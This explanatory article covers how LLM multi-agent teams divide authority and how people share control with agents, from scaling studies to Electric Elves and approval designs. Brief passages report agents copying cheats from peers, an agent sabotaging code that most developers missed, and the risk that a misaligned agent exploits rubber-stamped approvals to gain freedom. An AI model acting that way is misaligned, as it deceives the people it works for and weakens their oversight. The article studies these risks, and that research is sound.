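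Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings and a third looks at their operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it is a short chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. In one run, a centralised team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the agent that did the crafting could see both at once, so the extra agents added only messages.

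Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was their most robust statistical result, but it is only a rule of thumb. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already had a 63% success rate, while centralised teams did worse than a single agent on command-line work, where its success rate was 34%.

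Their best-known figures are for error growth: 17.2 times the single agent's level in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised, 5.1 in hybrid and 4.4 in centralised ones. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce, not how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents. In the statistical model, the error factor did not predict performance by itself once other features of the teams were taken into account. An orchestrator that checks results does seem to help, but by far less than these ratios suggest.

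A further test mixed strong and weak models in web research. For all three companies' models, centralised teams did better with a weak orchestrator and strong workers than the other way round. If that holds more widely, the agent with the most authority doesn't have to be the most capable one.

### Larger groups and newer models

Kim and colleagues estimated that the number of turns a team takes grows faster than its size, according to

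turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. This predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. They concluded that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the efficient size higher for building web applications. In that study, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight.

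Such limits depend on how much the agents have to read. Qi and colleagues at Meta built a system with no orchestrator and no direct messages, in which agents publish short notes to a shared store and search it when they need something. A search returns only a fixed number of notes, so an agent doesn't have to read more as the group grows. Notes that other agents have cited rank higher. Each agent chooses its own work based on what it finds.

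Qi and colleagues had agents running Claude-5-Sonnet, a newer model than any in the earlier study, look for contradictions planted in software manuals. One agent found 10.6% of them and eight found 57.5%. On web research, eight agents scored 79.8%, compared with 73.0% for eight that read all of each other's work and 72.0% for four that didn't communicate, using a similar amount of computing. Sharing can therefore still help when success rates are well above 45%. With a much smaller model, groups kept getting better at finding contradictions up to 128 agents, the largest size tested, but stopped improving at proving theorems after about sixteen.

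The ranking matters as much as the store. When Qi and colleagues stopped counting citations, the score of eight small-model agents on web research fell from 60.0% to 40.8%. The agents thus decide together whose work deserves attention, a decision an orchestrator would otherwise make. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats they saw others use, which suggests that a popular mistake could rise in the rankings in the same way.

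Qi and colleagues also tested the old argument about a single point of failure. When every agent had a one-in-five chance of missing each step, a rival system with an orchestrator lost more than half its score. Groups using the shared store kept working because notes remained available when the agents that wrote them missed a step.

A designer can delegate some parts of a task and keep others under central control. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, built a system with a dial that adjusts this division. At 0, a central controller handles the whole request, and at 1, a decentralised group does. In between, a coordinator splits the request into parts and sends each to the controller or the group, with probabilities that depend on the dial. An intermediate setting scored highest in five of six cases, though no single setting was best in all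 six.

The detailed results suggest, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, that part of the gain may come from splitting the request rather than from sharing control. Moving the dial from 0 to 0.0001 leaves practically every part with the central controller, and the only real change is that the coordinator splits the request first. Yet this raised the score on one set of reasoning problems from 22% to 75%, and on another from 24% to 41%. A mixture may still have some value of its own, because on competition mathematics, where splitting alone didn't help, the best intermediate setting scored 67%, against 62% for the controller and 48% for the decentralised group.

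### Specifying coordination apart from the agents

In most of these systems, the rules about who decides what are scattered through the agents' prompts and code. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose putting these rules in a separate coordination layer. The layer specifies which agents take part, who may send messages to whom, who has authority over which decisions, when agents wait for each other, how the system combines their outputs, when it stops, and what it does after a failure. It treats the agents as black boxes, so a designer could replace an orchestrator with a vote without rewriting them.

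The separation also makes comparisons fairer. If a team with a planner runs more searches than a single agent, its better results may come entirely from the extra information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave five arrangements the same model, tools and prompt template, and had them forecast 100 prediction-market questions. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they let the total amount of computing vary and counted greater use as a drawback. They had predicted how each arrangement would affect forecast quality, and three of the five predictions held. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between any two arrangements, so the study is stronger evidence for the method than for any particular arrangement.

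A separate specification also allows proofs. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) uses a notation that engineers developed for communication protocols, in which each agent is a vertical line and each message is an arrow between lines. The designer writes one workflow for the whole group. Every choice and loop in it has an owner, the one agent that decides which way to go. A program then derives each agent's instructions from the workflow.

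In their example, a planner decides whether its plan needs a review. If so, it sends the plan to a reviewer and then to an executor, and both report to an orchestrator. If the executor finishes first, an orchestrator that took messages as they came would not know whether to wait for a review. The derived instructions solve this by having the planner tell the orchestrator which branch it chose. Loops need similar messages. If one agent tosses a coin to decide whether the group repeats the loop, it must tell the others the result.

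Bollig and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that instructions derived in this way never deadlock. The result also covers workflows that a language model writes while the system is running, provided they follow the notation's rules. The model only has to describe what the group should do, and doesn't have to make sure that every message will have a waiting recipient.

The guarantee covers only the pattern of messages, not whether the plan is good, the reviewer notices a mistake, a tool returns the right data or the group completes its task. Even without deadlock, the work may never end, because the owner of a loop can keep choosing another round. The proof also assumes that messages arrive in the order sent, and an agent that crashes can still leave others waiting.

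The guarantee also requires every agent to follow its derived instructions, which is easy to arrange inside one company. But an airline that won't let outsiders run its seat sales is unlikely to accept a program derived from somebody else's workflow. It might agree to a workflow with a branch for each case where it wants the right to refuse, but that workflow could only specify what happens after a refusal, not prevent one.

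### A thousand agents on one proof

Large projects combine several of these arrangements. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its Claude models wrote in 11 days. According to a technical note from Anthropic, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, while the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports 29,500 intermediate theorems.

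Early attempts failed because agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so any agent could see which ones were ready to work on.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that in a second experiment, without that platform, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with general-purpose tools and no researcher directing them. The table shows who decided what.

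| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| **What to prove** | The researchers, who supplied 60 statements, including the theorem |
| **How to divide the work** | One lead agent |
| **Who does which part** | The lead, which assigned tasks, and the 999 helpers, which claimed them in a shared database |
| **How to prove a statement** | The agent working on it |
| **Whether a proof is valid** | A program that checked every submission |
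| **Whether a command may run** | A separate classifier that checked each command and file edit beforehand |

The lead could not have supervised the helpers closely. If each had asked it one question an hour, it would have had 3.6 seconds to answer each one. The database handled much of the coordination by recording claims, notes and finished work. Its transactions kept simultaneous claims from overwriting one another.

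The later run used a third as many output tokens as the first and produced a proof one-seventh as long. These improvements can't all be attributed to how the team was organised, because the agents also had a newer model, 47 results already proved in the first run, and a list of milestones to aim for.

Keeping a nominal hierarchy may still have helped. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they work with long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. A helper that receives a statement and returns a proof can be treated as a tool in this way.

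Delegating this task was also unusually safe because a computer can check a mathematical proof completely, so the helpers could work however they liked without an error getting into the result. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program without active human intervention, and a computer could test the program by using it to build the Linux operating system. When no such test exists, as with a legal opinion or a company's strategy, somebody has to judge each piece of work, and a lead with 999 helpers would not have time. Such a project would need smaller teams, several layers of reviewers, or a duty like the one Nguyen and colleagues propose, which requires every agent to check the work it delegates.

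## Sharing control between people and agents

Ana also has decision rights in the trip, but she can't use them the way an agent would. Her agent answers messages within seconds at any hour, while Ana may be in a meeting or asleep. If she gets more requests than she can consider properly, she starts approving them unread. She can also overrule her agent at any time, even after Ben has acted on what it told him.

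Her answers are still useful because she knows things that aren't in her diary, for example, that she would happily skip Thursday's staff meeting to see Ben. So a designer has to decide when the agent should ask her, how long it should wait, and what happens to Ben in the meantime.

### Fixed levels, mixed initiative and adjustable autonomy

One approach is to fix in advance how much a machine does by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this idea to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. At the lowest level, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer acts only with the person's approval, or gives the person a limited time to object. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman,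 Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lets the level differ between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, Ana's agent is highly automated when it searches for flights but not when it chooses one.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How Ana's trip would work |
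|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator | Ana plans the trip, and the agent looks things up when she asks. |
| **2** | Collaborator | They plan together and divide the work, and Ana can take over the agent's part. |
| **3** | Consultant | The agent plans the trip and asks for her preferences along the way. |
| **4** | Approver | The agent chooses everything but needs her approval before it pays. |
| **5** | Observer | The agent books the trip, and Ana can only watch or switch it off. |

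Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice that doesn't have to rise with its ability, so a very capable agent can still ask before every step. But choosing a level doesn't determine what the agent should do when the person who approves its actions can't be reached, for example because they are on a plane.

In a mixed-initiative system, a person and an agent work on a task together, and either can take the lead. Eric Horvitz's LookOut, a calendar assistant from 1999, estimated how likely its user was to want help with an appointment, then acted, did nothing or opened a dialogue. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe point out that mixed-initiative designs assume the person is always available, and that LookOut did not allow for a late answer or no answer at all.

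Adjustable autonomy lets the right to make decisions shift during a task, as it did among the ships that switched between command and consensus. Scerri and colleagues applied it to situations where people might not reply.

### Why the agent couldn't just wait

Electric Elves was a system of agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with its daily business. Each user had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk and order lunch. It reached people through their workstations, handheld computers and phones.

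Friday's hardest regular decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The first version learned from examples both what the user would do and when to leave the decision to the user. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer. When the user didn't reply, the other attendees sat in the meeting room without being told whether to start, which wasted their time but not the user's.

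The developers then had Friday act by itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes. This worked better but led to some bad mistakes. One Friday cancelled its group's weekly research meeting because the time limit forced it to choose. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director after generalising too far from its examples. A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

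A time limit prevents endless waiting, but when the limit runs out, the agent has no more information than when it decided to ask. Friday needed to weigh the harm from a wrong guess against the harm from further delay, and it needed a way to get more time.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as somebody makes the decision. The agent can hand the decision to a person, take it back, or change the arrangements with the rest of the team, usually by delaying the meeting. For example, Friday might ask its user, delay the meeting by 15 minutes if the user doesn't answer, keep waiting, and finally decide itself.

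To compare strategies, the agent estimates how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to answer, and what waiting costs the team. Let Q_u be the value of the user's decision and Q_a the value of the agent's. Let p(t) be the probability density of an answer at time t, S(T) the probability of no answer by time T, and W(t) the cost of having waited until t. If the agent asks and then decides by itself at time T, the expected utility is

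EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × (Q_u − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (Q_a − W(T)).

The integral covers the cases where the user answers in time, and the last term covers the rest. Delaying the meeting turns back the clock on the waiting cost, for a price. If the agent pays K at time d to delay the meeting by v, the total cost at a later time t is

W(d) + W(t − v) − W(d − v) + K.

Scerri and colleagues prove that no strategy is best in every situation, and that for any number of delays, there is a situation where the best strategy uses exactly that many.

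### When Ana's agent should stop waiting

At 14:00, Ana's agent asks her whether she can travel on Thursday. Suppose a decision by Ana is worth £100 on average, and a guess by her agent is worth £40 because it is sometimes wrong. Ben can't buy his ticket until he gets an answer, and each hour of waiting costs him £5. Suppose also that Ana's chance of answering in the next minute stays the same however long she has been silent.

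In this case, the formula reduces to a simple rule. The agent should keep waiting as long as

£60 ÷ (Ana's average answering time in hours) > the cost of the next hour.

If Ana takes two hours on average, the left side is £30 and the right side is £5, so the agent should wait. Neither side changes as time passes, so the agent should keep waiting until she answers. If she takes more than twelve hours on average, it should decide at once. Scerri and colleagues also conclude that, in general, when people answer at a steady rate and costs don't accelerate, an agent that is right to hand over a decision has no reason to take it back.

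Deadlines change this. Suppose fares start to climb at 18:00, and each hour after that costs Ben £50. His agent can pay £30 once to delay the increase by four hours. The table shows the expected value of four strategies, counting Ben's costs.

| Ana's average answering time | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, decide at 18:00 | Ask, extend at 18:00, decide at 22:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
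| **Half an hour** | £40 | £97 | £97 | £97 |
| **Two hours** | £40 | £78 | £83 | **£85** |
| **Twenty hours** | **£40** | −£737 | £33 | £2 |

If Ana usually answers within half an hour, her agent should hand her the decision and wait. The other two strategies that start by asking do almost as well, because she nearly always replies before 18:00. If she takes two hours, the agent should ask, extend the deadline and decide only if she is still silent at 22:00. If she is on a long journey and takes twenty hours, it should decide immediately.

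The extension is most useful in the middle case, where Ana takes two hours to answer on average. If she hasn't answered by 18:00, it would be worth paying up to £43 for it. It would be worth only £22 if she averaged half an hour, because she would probably answer soon anyway, and nothing if she averaged twenty hours. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where a delay had little value if the user was either very likely or very unlikely to answer.

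All of these figures add Ben's losses to Ana's gains. If Ana's agent ignored Ben's costs, it would wait for her every time, since £100 is more than £40. Friday could take colleagues' time into account because everyone belonged to one research group. When the agents have different owners, Ben's agent should protect him by setting its own deadline or charging for the wait.

### Electric Elves in use

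Scerri and colleagues had Friday choose its strategies with a Markov decision process, a standard planning method that finds the best action for every possible state. Each meeting had 2,800 states, defined by factors including the user's location and how many times the meeting had already been moved. Location mattered because users took about five minutes to answer at their workstations but about an hour on a handheld computer. The penalty for delaying a meeting grew with each delay, and the method effectively ruled out a fourth.

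The model's estimates show how much the situation affects the choice. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the estimated value was 14.8 for deciding at once, 41.9 for asking and then deciding, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, it was 14.6 for both deciding at once and asking and then deciding.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings moved or were cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes without being told to. The group exchanged very few emails about delays. The agents also ran seven auctions to choose presenters and settled five of them without human involvement.

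After the change of method, the agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. Their remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but they come from the developers' own research group, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. Some users started arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting. Some also disliked having their location on a web page.

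In experiments with the planner, Friday asked its user most often when delaying a meeting would do moderate harm. When a delay would do little harm, so would a wrong guess, and when it would do serious harm, Friday could confidently rule it out. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will always consult its user more when the stakes are higher.

A few people may also have to answer questions from many agents. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) assigned each decision about a large group of uncrewed aircraft to a small mobile program, which moved around the group until it got a person's input or made the decision itself.

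### When Ana overrules a promise

Suppose Ana's agent promises Ben, without asking her, that she is coming. Ben buys a £120 ticket that he can't return. An hour later, Ana sees the message and says no. She can stop her agent, but if it had the authority to promise on her behalf, the promise binds her and only Ben can release her from it, so overruling the agent breaks the promise.

Her agent could have reserved her right to refuse by making the promise conditional:

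C(Ana, Ben, Ana approves by 18:00, Ana comes on Thursday).

This is honest, but it gives Ben very little because Ana controls the condition. The deadline is the useful part, provided both sides treat silence as a refusal. Ben can then wait or buy early at his own risk.

Alternatively, Ana could keep the right to withdraw at any time by agreeing to pay for Ben's ticket if she does. This exit fee moves the risk from Ben to Ana, who decides whether to withdraw. But her agent can offer these terms only if she has already allowed it to risk £120 of her money.

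Ana could also forbid her agent to promise her attendance. It could propose days and hold seats, but only Ana could tell Ben she is coming. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out limits of this kind. An agent may be allowed only to observe, to make proposals, to act after approval, to act alone within set bounds, or also to pass some of its authority to other agents. If Ana overrules an agent that can only propose, she breaks no promise, but Ben has to wait for her answer every time.

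The best choice depends on how quickly Ana answers. Suppose she would overrule her agent one time in ten. If Ben buys at once, the average loss is £12. Ben bears it if Ana reserved the right to refuse, and Ana bears it if she agreed to pay. If Ben waits for her answer instead, at a cost of £5 an hour, he loses £10 when she takes two hours and £100 when she takes twenty. A quick owner can therefore make all the promises herself, while a slow one should let her agent make them and pay for the loss when she overrules it. In either case, Ben's agent needs to know what Ana's agent has the authority to promise.

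Sharing control is harder when several people can overrule the same agent, as when Ana's employer pays for the trip and wants her home by Friday. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in simulated situations where users had different goals and levels of authority. The models' priorities shifted when the users' goals conflicted. Such an agent might promise Ben Thursday at Ana's request, then withdraw the promise at her employer's request, even if Ana had the right to decide.

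### People working with several agents

Supervising several agents at once demands more of a person's attention. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers who ran several coding agents at a time, most commonly three. The developers had started doing this to fill time while waiting for one agent, but they missed requests for input and lost track of which agent was doing what. One described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" with five or six agents running.

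The researchers then built a tool that worked out which tasks depended on each other, kept a log of each agent's work and showed which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks completed, out of 6** | 4.19 | 5.69 |
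| **Tasks completed per minute** | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| **Most agents used at once** | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| **"I noticed when agents finished or needed me"** (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| **Feeling of control** (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| **Success in redirecting agents** (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The developers worked 63% faster and were much more aware of what their agents were doing, but the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. A person can also know that an agent needs help without knowing whether its work is right. The developers in the study didn't have to review code or merge changes, which is where pairs of coding agents had the most trouble in the tests by Khatua and colleagues. The gain in speed might shrink if they had to do this too.

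A person supervising several coding agents can't read everything they write. Long, Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. Three agents therefore write at least nineteen times as fast as their supervisor can read. The paper also cites an experiment with more than 100 developers, in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged their code. Even when a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

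People also distinguish between work they can still correct and work that has already reached someone else. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that organises a series of talks by emailing the speakers. Ten people used it in two sessions with simulated speakers. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to only 4.3, and didn't change significantly for emails that asked a speaker to clarify something. An email that offers a speaker a date commits the sender, who can't withdraw the offer without the speaker knowing.

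The participants trusted the agent more because it stopped when its rules didn't cover a case. For example, when a simulated speaker asked to appear by video, the agent asked its user what to do and added the answer to its rules. Two organisers later used it for three real events, with 27 invited speakers in all, and approved every action themselves. The ratings measure how comfortable people felt, which may not match how reliable the agent was.

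### Approving each decision or setting limits in advance

The strongest reason to ask a person each time is that nobody can list every exception beforehand. For example, Ana may reject a good flight because her sister has just gone into hospital. Asking also makes clear who is responsible and catches mistakes before they become irreversible.

But approval protects Ana only if she thinks about what she is approving. Feng and colleagues warn that people who only approve requests may start to rubber-stamp them, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more freedom. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that oversight is "only as good as the human's capacity to perform it", and proposes sending questions to people according to how busy they are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks,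 dropping targets that reward quick approval, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from what they approve, which would rule Ana out of deciding whether her employer should pay for a trip to see her friend.

Limits set in advance keep working while Ana is asleep, and Ben's agent can find out about them before it relies on a promise. In Electric Elves, for instance, users could forbid Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime, or require it to ask them in certain situations. Ten such rules, combined from all the users, excluded 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the planner. Friday still had a great many strategies to choose from, and no single user was able or willing to supply ten rules. Limits can therefore rule out the worst outcomes, but the agent still needs good judgement within them.

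Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. A certificate could help strangers decide how far to trust an agent, though a new tool or setting could invalidate it. Limits on individual agents can also fail when several act together. If three agents may each spend £200 on Ana's trip, together they can spend £600 without breaking a rule. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns more generally that a group of individually safe agents isn't necessarily safe, so some limits have to apply to the whole group.

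In practice, people combine the two approaches. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers revise their agents' plans and configure the agents to avoid particular mistakes before work starts, then monitor and review them. It makes sense to set limits for choices that are frequent and easy to undo, and to ask a person about those that would cause problems if reversed, especially for somebody else. Ana could set a maximum price and a list of possible days, let her agent search and hold seats within those limits, and have it ask her only before telling Ben that she is coming.
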